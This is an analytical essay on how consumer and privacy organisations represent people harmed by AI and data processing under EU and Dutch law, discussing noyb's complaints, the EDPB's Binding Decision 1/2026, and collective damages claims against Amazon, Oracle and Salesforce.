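# Representative organisations acting for people affected by AI: evidence from data protection and consumer law

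## Why people affected by AI rarely complain for themselves

A representative organisation is a non-profit body that complains to a regulator or goes to court on behalf of others. In the European Union, consumer associations and privacy groups have done this for years under consumer law and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Companies and governments now use artificial intelligence to rank job applicants, set prices, screen benefit claims and choose what people read, and the people affected usually see only the outcome. Can an organisation act for people who do not know that a system has affected them?

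People harmed by AI often don't notice the harm, because developers and users of AI systems disclose little about how the systems work or where they run. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool, for example, gets the same email as one rejected for being less qualified. Even an applicant who suspects bias must still prove the harm and trace it to the tool. Most legal systems assume that whoever suffers a wrong will notice it and object. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, points out that EU law on harm from AI depends mainly on individuals bringing their own challenges, and she lists this "knowledge gap problem" among the reasons why they don't.

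The other main obstacle for an affected person is the "threshold problem", where she knows about the harm but it is too small to be worth contesting. The European Commission's *Representative Actions Directive*, a guide to the 2020 EU law of that name on group lawsuits for consumers, adds uncertainty about one's rights and psychological reluctance. These obstacles need different remedies. A free one-click complaint form would help a good deal with the threshold problem but wouldn't close the knowledge gap, because people don't complain about harm they haven't noticed.

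Smuha also describes an "egocentrism problem", in which people consent to practices in exchange for personal gain. By consenting, they seem to waive the right that a third party might later want to invoke for them.

### One million people and €20 each

Suppose a company's pricing algorithm unlawfully overcharges one million people by €20 each. Complaining means finding the right authority, finding receipts and filling in forms, which takes time worth €50 to each person. Even someone certain of getting the €20 back would end up €30 worse off, so nobody complains. If everybody did, they would spend time worth €50 million to recover €20 million.

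An organisation that investigates and argues the case once for all the victims might spend €100,000, which is ten cents per victim, or half a percent of the total loss. On money alone, the case is worth bringing if the chance of recovering the full sum is better than one in two hundred.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, still gives the standard explanation for why a million affected people don't each put in ten cents to hire someone to act for them. Olson argued that people in a large group will not necessarily act together on a common interest, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal, because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, and no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. Social scientists had previously assumed that groups act on common interests much as individuals act on personal ones.

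In the example, suppose each ten-cent contribution raises the chance of winning by one in a million. That increase is worth €20 to the group but only 0.002 cents to the contributor, so contributing is a bad bargain for each of the million people.

Small stakes are only part of the reason people rarely complain. If the overcharge were €80, a person who complained alone would come out €30 ahead. But if one successful complaint forced the company to repay everyone, a person who waited for someone else to complain would get the full €80 at no cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards its cost, and each of the million people affected would have a reason to be one.

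Olson listed three effects that together make it harder for a group to act as it grows. Each member's share of the benefit shrinks, a handful of members are less likely to gain enough to pay for everyone, and organising costs more. He called such large groups "latent". They can still act if members are compelled to join, as when a union makes membership a condition of the job, or if only members get a private reward, such as cheap insurance. They can also act if one member has a very large stake. If a single business among the million had lost €500,000, it might have paid for the whole case, and the rest would have benefited for free.

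Olson expected groups without any of these to stay silent. His "forgotten groups" included migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his theory, observes that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly in their interest.

Representative organisations fall outside this theory, though, because Olson assumed self-interested members. He conceded that his argument was not much use for studying philanthropic bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, hardly any of whose members can have had a personal stake in the death penalty. Outsiders who care about a problem can likewise pay the €100,000. But Olson also noted that organisations often perish if they do nothing for their members. A body funded by outsiders, speaking for a million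 people who have never heard of it, does not face that pressure from the people it speaks for.

### Patrols and fire alarms

A regulator could avoid these problems by looking for breaches itself. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) drew a distinction that people still use here, between two ways the US Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it lets citizens and interest groups do the monitoring, gives them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and steps in when somebody raises the alarm. According to Magazinnik's MIT lecture course, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, legislators prefer alarms because somebody else bears the cost of monitoring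 and they spend their own effort only on what their voters care about.

US workplace agencies can open an audit on their own initiative or wait for an employee to complain, and they rely heavily on complaints, according to *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). The article reports that the law professor Daiquiri Steele proposes moving towards regular, proactive checks because employees who fear retaliation keep quiet.

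Fire-alarm oversight works only if somebody is in a position to raise the alarm. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994), a later formal model of the same idea, describes the people who do so as constituents with both an interest in what an agency does and information about it. Of Smuha's obstacles, the threshold problem removes the interest, or at least any interest strong enough to act on, and the knowledge gap removes the information. If a complaint system depends on people who lack both, the regulator receives no complaints and cannot tell whether that is because the industry obeys the law or because the people affected are unable to complain.

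The best measurements of the gap between breaches and complaints come from workplace law. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed US retail and food service workers and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards, most of them serious ones involving minimum wage, overtime or unpaid time. Of the workers with violations, 26.5% complained to anyone, mainly to management, and 1.4% reported to a state or federal agency.

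The few complaints that people do make also don't point reliably to where the problems are worst. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, a study of wage and safety law, found that compliance explained only a relatively small part of where complaints came from. An agency that sends its inspectors wherever the complaints are will miss many violations.

These figures do not carry over to AI directly. Weil and colleagues trace the silence to fear of retaliation, which a customer of an online shop has much less reason to feel. But a worker can usually tell that a shift went unpaid, while an applicant ranked 400th by an algorithm cannot see the ranking. The survey also found that unionisation was associated with an eight-fold higher rate of complaints to government. Unionised workplaces may differ in other ways, so the union may not be the whole cause, but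 the result fits the idea that an organisation can supply what individuals need to complain but lack.

An organisation that complains on behalf of others also has its own motives. Lupia and McCubbins stress that an informed third party can mislead those who rely on it, and that they can learn from it only if they know something about its incentives. A regulator is in this position when it hears from one well-organised group but from none of the million people the group describes.

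### Whose harm is it?

So far the harm has been money taken from identifiable people. Smuha argues that AI also causes other kinds of harm, and illustrates them all with a biased facial recognition system. Individual harm falls on a particular person, such as a woman whom the police stop because the system confused her face with someone else's. Collective harm is the sum of such injuries to everyone the system treats this way, who may be strangers with nothing in common but the colour of their skin. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people who are never filmed, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

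Olson's argument applies in full whether societal harm is something distinct or the sum of harms to many small individual interests. In both cases, nobody's own share is big enough to prompt a complaint.

Representative organisations are fairly well suited to dealing with collective harm, because it has victims who can in principle be counted and whom a court can compensate. They are poorly suited to dealing with societal harm, which Smuha notes tends to appear late and to build up from many uses of many systems, so there may be no single company to accuse. There may also be no breach. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside the EU's rules, which focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm. If nobody has broken a rule, an organisation can campaign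 for a new one but cannot bring a case.

Some groups, such as non-users and people abroad, are hard to represent whatever the type of harm. A person who never opened an account receives no notice, accepts no terms and has no customer service to write to, yet a company can use data gathered from someone else to target them, even if they gave it nothing. Smuha compares AI with pollution, where a resident of one city may ignore a factory whose smoke harms people in another city, country or generation. The EU's scheme for consumer lawsuits works across borders, but only those between member states.

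Future people can't complain, join or withdraw from a lawsuit, or receive compensation. An organisation also can't ask them what they want, as it can with some affected non-users and people abroad, so anyone who invokes their interests has to guess what those are.

### Mandates, designations and what an organisation can ask for

An organisation that speaks for any of these groups may say that it is "mandated" to do so, which can mean two different things. Either an identified person has instructed it to act, as Article 80 of the GDPR allows, or a state has approved it as fit to bring cases, as EU states do when they designate "qualified entities" to sue for consumers. It is clearer to call the first a mandate and the second a designation.

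The difference matters most for people who don't know they have been harmed. They won't sign an instruction about an injury they haven't noticed, so an organisation that depends on mandates can't act for them. To help them, it needs the right to act without an individual's instruction. A designation can supply that right. It shows that a public authority found the organisation suitable, but it doesn't show that any consumer agrees with the organisation.

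An organisation with the right to act can file a complaint, which asks a public authority to investigate a suspected breach and decide on it. The authority has powers that a charity lacks, such as demanding documents, and does much of the work. But the organisation gives up control of the pace and outcome to the authority.

The organisation can instead seek an injunction, an order to stop or change a practice. According to EUR-Lex's *Consumer protection*, the official summary of the Representative Actions Directive, the order may be provisional or final, may prohibit a practice that is about to begin, and under some national laws may oblige the company to publish the decision or a correction. The organisation does not have to prove that any individual lost money, or that the company acted intentionally or carelessly. An injunction is therefore well suited to harm that victims cannot see.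 In the overcharging example, it would protect all one million people from the next overcharge, including those who never learn of the case, but the company would keep the €20 million it had already taken.

Recovering the overcharge requires redress, meaning compensation, repair, replacement, a price reduction, a refund or the end of a contract. The European Commission explains that consumers benefit automatically from an injunction, but that states may require them to opt in to redress, so that only those who join the action share in the result. People who do not know they were overcharged will not join, and those who do know may not bother for €20. If fewer than 5,000 of the million sign up, the claim is worth less than the €100,000 it costs to bring. States may also choose an opt-out rule, under which the case covers everyone who does not withdraw. The claim is then for the full €20 million,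 but somebody has to find a million people who may not know that the company owes them anything.

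## Acting with or without an individual's instruction

Article 80 of the GDPR gives an organisation two ways to act for other people, but only the first, under Article 80(1), is available everywhere in the EU. It lets a person mandate a non-profit body to represent her. The body must exist lawfully in a member state, have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection. It can then complain to a data protection authority on her behalf, take that authority to court over its handling of the complaint, and sue the company she is complaining about. It can claim compensation for her only where national law allows it.

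Article 80(2) allows a state to let the same bodies complain and sue without a mandate if they consider that someone's use of personal data has infringed people's rights. This does not include claiming compensation. Recital 142, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, adds that an organisation may not be allowed to claim it without a mandate.

Only a few states have taken up this option, and some of them only in part. France lets qualified associations file complaints independently, according to a commentary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Belgian DPA decision on NOYB cookie complaints* (2025). German consumer associations can sue without a mandate under consumer and competition laws that are older than the GDPR. Dutch law lets foundations sue for whole groups, but the EU Court of Justice still has to decide whether they may claim GDPR damages that way. Austria and Belgium have not used the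 option, and the longest dispute over Article 80 so far has been between their authorities.

After a review required by the Data Protection Act 2018, the UK government announced in February 2021 that it would not change the law to let organisations act without a mandate. It saw too little evidence of systemic failings, and it doubted that the benefit to individuals would outweigh the burden on businesses, the regulator and the courts. The first reason is weak, because a lack of complaints is poor evidence that companies obey the law. In November 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled out one possible alternative when it refused, in *Lloyd v Google*, to let one man claim a uniform sum for some four million iPhone users without proving what had happened to each of them.

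### Suing Meta on nobody's instruction

The EU Court of Justice has twice interpreted Article 80(2) broadly in the same lawsuit. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Meta over Facebook's App Center, where users could play free games made by other companies. By pressing the button to play, a user let the game company collect personal data and post on the user's behalf. The federation argued that the on-screen notice did not explain this properly and asked for an injunction. No user had asked it to sue, and it did not claim that Meta had infringed any particular user's rights.

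In case C-319/20, decided in April 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR allows national law to let an organisation sue without an individual's instruction. The consumer federation that brought the case did not have to name anyone in advance and could instead identify a category or group of people. It did not have to show that a specific person had suffered an infringement, only that the data processing was liable to affect the rights of identifiable people. The Court saw a preventive purpose in this, because an organisation can act before anyone has a grievance.

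Germany had not passed a new law to make use of Article 80(2), but the Court accepted that the country's existing rules on unfair commercial practices, consumer protection and invalid contract terms were enough.

The German judges then asked the narrower question of whether an organisation can sue over a company's failure to inform people. Article 80(2) covers rights infringed "as a result of the processing", and this failure arguably happens before any processing starts. In case C-757/22, decided in July 2024, the Court held that an organisation may sue where a company has not told people clearly why it is collecting their data and who will receive it. The ruling matters because people who don't know that a system affects them have often not been told about it. If the Court had ruled the other way, organisations could have sued over what a company did with the data but not over its failure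 to inform people.

### When many complaints become an abuse

In a country that has not adopted Article 80(2) of the GDPR, an organisation needs complainants, and it needs many complaints to change an industry's practice. Article 57(4) lets a data protection authority refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or charge a fee for them.

The Austrian authority used this power against a man who had lodged 77 complaints against different companies in about twenty months. In case C-416/23, decided in January 2025, the Court of Justice held that a large number of complaints is not enough to make them excessive. A person whose data many companies have misused may need to complain about each of them. The authority has to show an abusive intention, which it may find if the complaints were not objectively necessary to protect the person's rights.

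This rests on a general rule against abusing EU law, with a two-part test that the Court has applied since a case in 2000 about potato starch. A German company had exported starch to Switzerland, collected the EU's export refunds and had the starch brought straight back. The objective part of the test asks whether the circumstances show that the purpose of the rules has not been achieved, despite formal compliance. The refunds were meant to help European goods compete abroad, and the returned starch did not do so. The subjective part asks whether the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it. An authority that alleges abuse has to establish both parts.

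### How noyb's complaints failed in Belgium

noyb, short for "none of your business", is a privacy group based in Vienna. In August 2020 it complained to the Belgian authority about flair.be, a magazine website belonging to the publisher Roularta, which allegedly sent visitors' data to Google in the United States. The complainant was a trainee at noyb who lived in Vienna and spoke no Dutch, one of the site's two languages.

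According to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Decision on the merits 112/2024* (2024), noyb chose the theme, the type of breach and the website, then asked trainees and staff whether they would like to "become" data subjects, the GDPR's term for people whose data someone processes. One trainee briefly visited the site and signed a mandate. The authority found that the trainee had acted voluntarily and stood by the complaint, and its own inspectors had established that the breaches took place.

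The authority dismissed the complaint on 6 September 2024. It reasoned that a mandate is an instruction from the person to the organisation, whereas here the organisation had instructed the person. Recital 142 of the GDPR refers to someone who "considers" that her rights have been infringed, which the authority took to mean that the grievance must exist before the representative becomes involved.

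On the same day, the authority reached the opposite result in a similar case against Mediahuis, another publisher. The complainant was also a noyb intern, but he said he had started the project himself and picked the website before asking noyb to represent him. The authority accepted his account. Mediahuis appealed to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal that reviews regulators' decisions, and won on 19 March 2025. The court held that the authority had made a manifest error in finding "no indication" of abuse.

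The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Draft Decision of 18 September 2025* describes this judgment with some unease. Nothing in the Mediahuis file showed that noyb had chosen the websites and assigned them to the intern, but the Market Court presumed that it had. The court did not examine whether Mediahuis had broken the law, and neither the authority nor noyb appealed. On 26 June 2025 the authority dismissed 16 more noyb complaints, all about cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask visitors to accept tracking. As Clifford Chance points out, it did not assess whether any of the banners was lawful.

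One more of these complaints, against the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, took a different course, because noyb had lodged it in Austria.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2021 | noyb records its technical findings on VRT's website vtwonen.be |
| 30 May 2021 | noyb sends VRT a draft complaint and urges it to change the banner |
| 31 May 2021 | noyb announces 560 such drafts to companies in 33 countries and plans for up to 10,000 |
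| 2 August 2021 | The complainant, an intern at noyb, signs a mandate |
| 10 August 2021 | noyb lodges the complaint with the Austrian authority |
| 6 June 2023 | The Austrian authority passes the complaint to Belgium |
| 18 September 2025 | The Belgian authority proposes to dismiss it as abusive |
| 22 September 2025 | The Austrian authority objects |

The order of these dates was central to the Belgian case. noyb had a "target list" and software that scanned websites and generated complaints, and it had a finished draft two months before it had a complainant. The authority considered that this met the objective part of the abuse test. For the subjective part, it argued that noyb wanted to complain in its own right, which neither Belgian nor Austrian law allows it to do, and used interns to achieve this.

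The authority's best argument was that if an organisation may recruit complainants for a campaign it has already designed, it can do under Article 80(1) almost everything that Article 80(2) leaves national parliaments to decide whether to allow. A parliament's decision not to allow it would then have very little effect.

The authority also raised a concern about loyalty. A representative should put the interests of the person it represents first, but an organisation's policy goals are tied to other interests. The authority said that the board's strategic objectives and donors' wishes could in practice take precedence over the mandate.

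### Why the Board sent the case back

When a company's data processing affects people in several countries, the authority where the company is based leads the case and the others may object to its draft decision. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit. Austria had a practical reason to object, because the GDPR requires the authority that received a complaint to issue the decision rejecting it. Austria would therefore have had to issue a dismissal that its own courts would very likely have quashed. The Austrian Federal Administrative Court had already held in a similar case that employees of an organisation like noyb may complain about breaches they have come across themselves. Austria also pointed out that no other authority had treated the cookie banner complaints as an abuse.

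VRT argued that the Board had no power to decide the matter, because the dispute was not about whether VRT had infringed the GDPR. The Board disagreed because dismissing a complaint is also a way of applying the GDPR, so the other authorities can challenge a dismissal. Otherwise, a single national authority could refuse to hear representative organisations' complaints about every company based in its country, and nobody outside that country could do much about it.

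In Binding Decision 1/2026, published on 14 July 2026, the Board ordered Belgium to examine the complaint on its merits. The Board called it "obvious" that noyb had led an organised project with preselected targets and automated tools. But it found that the objective part of the test was not met, because a person had successfully mandated an organisation to complain for them, which is the purpose of Articles 77 and 80(1).

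This is the weakest step in the Board's reasoning, because it comes close to treating a valid mandate as proof that the purpose of mandates has been achieved. Months earlier, the Court of Justice had warned that formal compliance does not rule out abuse. In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), it accepted that a person's request to a company for their own data could be abusive if made only to set up a compensation claim. The Board answered that nobody had asked VRT for money or shown that the complainant stood to gain anything except an end to the alleged infringement.

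Belgium's argument about the two paragraphs deserved a fuller reply than it got. Article 80(1), unlike Article 80(2), requires a real person to encounter the banner, agree to complain and stand behind the complaint afterwards. A parliament that declines the Article 80(2) option therefore still excludes every case in which an organisation has no such person.

On the subjective part, the Board declined to separate noyb's aims from the complainant's, because the right to complain belongs to the complainant and noyb acts on their behalf. It then looked for signs that noyb had pursued its own interests and found "no concrete evidence" for the claim about noyb's board and donors. noyb had submitted that its board takes no part in day-to-day litigation, that its legal team runs almost all cases alone, and that it accepts only volunteers with a personal interest in its cause.

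These are noyb's own statements, and a board that stays out of daily litigation can still decide which campaigns to run. But an authority that alleges abuse must prove it, and the Belgian authority had argued only that such interests "may come into play", without pointing to a donor, a board decision or a conflict with what the complainant wanted. The Board therefore found the allegation unproven, but it did not find that donors have no influence. It also noted that its decision does not prejudge other cases, even between the same parties. An authority would have a much stronger case if it held, for example, a letter in which a donor asks for complaints against a competitor.

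### Would this open the floodgates?

The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald argues in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* that any activist body can now copy noyb's model on a large scale. As the firm reads it, the organisation designs and runs everything, and the individual only supplies the signature that Article 80(1) requires. It expects that authorities will rarely be able to prove abuse, so companies will rarely get such complaints dismissed.

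I'd put numbers on the fear before judging it.

The Belgian authority cites well over 100,000 GDPR complaints a year across the European Economic Area and just under 4,000 staff, or about 25 complaints per person on top of their other duties. Filing all 560 of noyb's drafts would have added about half a percent to a year's complaints, while the 10,000 it planned for would have added up to a tenth, which would be a real burden.

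But the burden on authorities comes from the software and the number of faulty banners, and it would be the same whoever signed the complaints. Clifford Chance reports that the Belgian authority is willing to support changing the law to let organisations complain without a mandate. noyb could then send the same complaints from the same software without finding an intern to give it a mandate. Authorities can also handle similar complaints together. The EDPB set up a taskforce for the cookie banner complaints in 2021 and published a common report on them in 2023.

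In a related objection, Clifford Chance argues that authorities with too few staff should spend their time on substantial harm rather than on technical violations detached from anyone's real concerns. The complainants in these cases had indeed shown no earlier interest in the websites. Their lack of earlier interest is hard to use as a test of importance, however, because few people complain about a small harm even when the total harm is large.

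### Five million Amazon customers

The Belgian dispute was about complaints, and nobody asked for money. C-523/25, a Dutch case against Amazon, is about whether an organisation can claim compensation for people who have not instructed it.

Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland (SDBN), a Dutch foundation, sued Amazon for allegedly processing its customers' data unlawfully. It acts for about five million Dutch account holders, according to Privacy-Web's *Rechtbank Rotterdam stelt prejudiciele vragen over collectieve actie tegen Amazon* (2024). The lawsuit relies on the WAMCA, the Dutch law on collective damages claims, which took effect in 2020 and covers Dutch residents unless they opt out. The Rotterdam court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice on 23 July 2025, according to Houthoff's *Recent developments in data protection August 2025* (2025).

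The Official Journal's *Case C-523/25, Stichting Data Bescherming Nederland* (2025) sets out the court's five questions. The first three concern the foundation and cover whether Dutch law may add its own admissibility tests, such as representativeness, to those in Article 80(1), and whether an organisation needs a track record in data protection. The fourth is whether Article 80 rules out a damages claim by an organisation that the people concerned have not instructed. The fifth is whether their ability to opt out changes the answer. Under the WAMCA, a person has two chances to opt out, first after the court has appointed the representative and again if the parties reach a settlement.

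The text of the GDPR supports Amazon's position. As Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) explains, the Rotterdam court's doubt arose because Article 80(2) does not refer to the right to compensation, and recital 142 supports the same reading. Dutch courts had nevertheless been allowing compensation claims brought without individuals' instruction. The *Applied country report the Netherlands 2024* considered it fairly clear that Article 80 does not prevent these claims, and relied on a 2023 judgment of the Amsterdam District Court in a case against TikTok.

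One way to reconcile the two is to treat a person who has had two chances to leave, and used neither, as having accepted the representative. That is at least arguable for people who have heard of the case, but those who haven't heard of it have not accepted anything, and a group of five million will include many of them. The better argument for the Dutch system is that it protects these people without relying on their agreement. They can receive money they would never have claimed, and they can still withdraw if they find out in time.

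Other cases also depend on the Court of Justice's answer. The Amsterdam District Court has paused a collective action against Google. In the TikTok case, CMS, a law firm, reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended its assessment of the GDPR claims but let the rest of the case continue. The same question arises in a €10 billion claim against Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of ten million Dutch internet users. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled when Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) reviewed these cases on 3 August 2026.

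If the Court requires individual mandates, SDBN will have to sign people up. If one customer in a hundred joined, its claim would shrink from five million people to 50,000. Such a ruling should not prevent injunctions, since C-319/20 allows organisations to seek them without a mandate where national law does. The Representative Actions Directive provides a second route to court. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining collective redress* that the Directive covers the GDPR, so qualified entities can seek injunctions over GDPR breaches that affect consumers. This route does not help job applicants or benefit claimants, who are not acting as consumers.

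### A mandate from people who don't know

A mandate rule is designed for a person who notices a problem, decides that it infringes her rights and then looks for someone to represent her. noyb instead found the breach first and then a person to represent. Since the Board's decision, this is no longer enough to make a complaint abusive.

The method works for cookie banners because anybody can become an affected person by opening a web page. It would work much less well for a system that ranks job applicants, and hardly at all for one that screens benefit claims, because an intern cannot become a benefit claimant at will. The organisation would have to find a real claimant whom the system had assessed, and it does not know who they are, although the agency that runs the system does. Some claimants would reply to an advertisement, but they would know only that the agency had turned them down,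 not whether the system had contributed to the decision.

Suppose a former employee gives an organisation documents showing that a benefits agency's system unlawfully uses claimants' health data. In a state that has fully adopted Article 80(2), the organisation can complain straight away and describe the people affected as everyone who has claimed since the system came into use. In Belgium or Austria, even with these documents, it would still need to find one claimant willing to authorise it to act.

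## How courts and states decide who is fit to represent a group

When an organisation can act without instructions from the people it represents, a state or court has to decide whether it is fit to do so. In Europe, a ministry can approve organisations in advance. A court can require proof that the group supports the organisation, or it can look instead at the organisation's purpose and expertise.

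### Approval in advance

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), sets six criteria for an organisation that wants to sue for consumers in another member state. It must be a legal person with at least twelve months of public activity in consumer protection. Its statutes must show a legitimate interest in protecting consumers. It must be a non-profit and must not be insolvent. Nobody with an economic interest in the lawsuit, other than consumers, may influence the organisation, and it must have procedures to prevent traders and funders from influencing it. It must also publish, in plain language, evidence that it meets these criteria, along with its general sources of funding and its membership structure.

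States choose their own criteria for approving organisations to bring domestic cases, though they may use the six that the Directive sets for cross-border cases. They may also approve an organisation for a single domestic case, which the Directive does not allow for cross-border cases.

An organisation must disclose its membership structure, but it doesn't need any members. The criteria also barely cover competence, and a year of publishing advice for shoppers might well meet the requirement for past activity.

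An organisation that meets these criteria can sue anywhere in the EU. Courts in other member states must accept the official list of qualified entities as proof of standing, and may only check whether the organisation's statutory purpose justifies its taking the particular case. The state that approved the organisation must reassess it at least every five years and withdraw the status if it no longer qualifies. Because an organisation could lose its independence between reviews, for example by taking on a new funder, the Directive also lets the defendant raise justified concerns about it with the court. Defendants have a strong motive to look for such problems, and can start with the information the organisation must disclose.

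Ireland had five qualified entities by May 2026. Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' articles, lists them as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (designated in June 2024), noyb (October 2024), Digital Rights Ireland (July 2025), and two German consumer associations, Euroconsum and Whizzbang (both 12 May 2026). In mid-June 2026 the EU had 81 qualified entities that could sue across borders, an average of three per member state.

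Three of the five entities Ireland has designated are foreign, including noyb, which is Austrian. This is in tension with the Directive, which describes a cross-border entity as a legal person constituted under the law of the state that designates it. If organisations can apply in any country and every court must accept the result, the least demanding ministry in Europe could end up setting the standard for all of them. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which is enough to explain why organisations applied there, and nothing suggests that any of them did so because the ministry was less demanding.

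Houthoff reports that in May 2026, in SOMI's case against X, the Amsterdam District Court accepted how SOMI is organised because it is a designated Dutch qualified entity, but asked for more information about its funding.

### Ten million people and 75,000 clicks

An organisation without that status faces stricter requirements in the Netherlands. The WAMCA requires it to be "sufficiently representative" in view of its support base and the size of the claims. Parliament tightened the rules in 2020, when it first let organisations claim damages, to keep out claimants that had commercial motives of their own or were not competent. The people represented also have more at stake in a damages claim than in an injunction, because the judgment binds everyone in the group who doesn't opt out in time.

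The foundation behind the leading case, The Privacy Collective, was set up on 29 May 2020. Five days later it wrote to the software companies Oracle and Salesforce to hold them liable for privacy violations, and by mid-August it had sued them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Consumer privacy group files privacy breach court case against Oracle and Salesforce* (2020). It accuses them of using cookies, small files that let a company recognise a browser, to build profiles of ten million Dutch internet users and sell these to advertisers. The companies say that they only supply software and that their customers decide how to use it. The foundation wants €10 billion in total. As evidence of support, it pointed to a button on its website that visitors had clicked more than 75,000 times.

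The Amsterdam District Court refused to hear the case on 29 December 2021. The text above the button asked visitors to support taking two technology companies to court, but it named neither company and did not describe the victims. The foundation had recorded only IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, so it could not show that the people who clicked had ever had one of the cookies on their devices. It also could not consult them about the lawsuit.

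The foundation had argued that collecting more personal data would violate the GDPR, which forbids organisations to gather more than they need. This is awkward for a privacy group, but an organisation that needs names to prove its support can ask supporters for them.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 18 June 2024. *Ontvankelijkheid bij collectieve schadevergoedingsactie wegens privacyschendingen van internetgebruikers* (van der Kooij, 2024) reproduces the judgment with a commentary. The judges pointed out that parliament had deliberately not set a number and had allowed foundations, which have no members, to sue, so free riding was permissible. The foundation had to show only that a "non-negligible" number of people supported the case, not that the whole group wanted it. The judges also relied on declarations of support from the Consumentenbond, the main Dutch consumer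 association, and several privacy groups, which suggested that Dutch internet users saw the practice as a problem.

To consult the roughly ten million people it represents, the foundation used newsletters, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and a sounding board of about ten people. The judges considered this enough at this stage, because a duty to register supporters would come close to an opt-in system.

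Both companies went to the Supreme Court. Oracle (2024) complained that the appeal judges had charitably overlooked the foundation's defects. Salesforce (2024) described the clicks as the product of an aggressive advertising campaign by a body set up solely to bring this claim. On 17 July 2026 the Supreme Court set the appeal judgment aside but did not fully return to the first judgment.

| | District Court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2024 | Supreme Court, 2026 |
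|---|---|---|---|
| Support required | A sufficiently large part of the victims | A number of people that is not negligible | A sufficiently large part of the whole group |
| Clicks on the website | Not evidence of support | Evidence, together with other support | Not enough unless they come from members of the group |
| Backing from other organisations | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |

What counts as "sufficiently large" depends on the circumstances. The number of members or registered victims is one indicator, but neither membership nor registration is compulsory. A court can instead infer that a sufficiently large part of the group supports the case if the people who have joined an organisation form a "balanced reflection" of the whole group.

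Lawyers disagree slightly about how much the ruling settles. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) concludes that organisations will need concrete evidence and figures to show that a substantial proportion of the group supports them. Wijn & Stael's *De Hoge Raad verduidelijkt bepaalde aspecten van ontvankelijkheid onder de WAMCA* (2026) stresses that nobody yet knows what proportion is enough. Even if each of the 75,000 clicks came from a different victim, they would represent only 0.75% of the group of ten million. The Court of Appeal in The Hague must now assess the foundation's support at the time of its decision, so the foundation can still gather more. Six years after the foundation sued, no court has considered whether Oracle or Salesforce broke the law.

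The "balanced reflection" route has a statistical problem, because people choose to join an organisation and so are not a random sample of the group. If a pollster picks 1,000 members of a group at random and 600 back the lawsuit, support in the whole group is very likely between 57% and 63%, whether the group has one million members or ten million. By contrast, suppose an organisation recruits its own members and only one person in a thousand supports the case. A group of ten million would still contain 10,000 supporters, and the organisation could assemble a list of 1,000 of them with the same mix of ages, incomes and regions as the whole group. That list would not reflect the group's opinion of the lawsuit.

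A court that wants to use this route would do better to ask for a random survey that describes the case neutrally. The Privacy Collective submitted surveys on appeal, but the judges agreed that the surveys' questions and methods were open to some criticism and reached their decision without them.

Researchers who evaluated the WAMCA for the Dutch parliament had already found the requirement too vague, according to Freshfields' *Five years on* (2025). Judges sometimes counted supporters and sometimes looked at reputation and track record, and it was unclear when they should use each approach. The researchers thought counting works badly for claims brought on ideological grounds, and proposed judging quality instead, at least in public-interest cases. They also suggested a certificate for organisations that sue repeatedly, which would give them a lighter check in each new case. They had found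 no examples of commercial claimants sacrificing the group's interests.

Some politicians want a stricter requirement. According to a Dutch senate document, the SGP, a conservative Protestant party, believes that many citizens do not feel represented by organisations claiming to act in the general interest, and that parliament is the proper place to defend that interest. The party also objects that judges decide such cases on vaguely worded norms. This objection has some force when an organisation relies on a general duty of care, but much less when it asks a court to apply a detailed law such as the GDPR, because elected politicians have then already decided what the general interest requires.

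### Can people support a claim they have never heard of?

In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward argues that representation begins when somebody claims to speak for a group, with or without an election. In making the claim, that person also describes the group and sometimes defines its boundaries for the first time. Saward distinguishes the people a claim is meant to cover from those who recognise themselves in it. He considers a claim legitimate if the people concerned accept it under conditions in which they could reasonably judge it and say no.

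The Privacy Collective's lawsuit is an extreme example of how a group can be defined. Its original claim covered people in the Netherlands with a device on which Oracle had placed a cookie named "bku", or Salesforce one named "_kuid_". Few people know whether they belong to that group, let alone think of themselves as members. The claim is meant to cover ten million people, and it is unknown how many of those who clicked the button to support it recognised themselves in that definition.

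Almost none of the other group members have heard of the claim, so Saward's condition cannot yet be met. The condition is a reasonable test of democratic legitimacy, but it doesn't help a judge, who must choose a representative at the start of the case. The Dutch opt-out notice comes closest to what Saward has in mind, but it goes out only after the court has made that choice.

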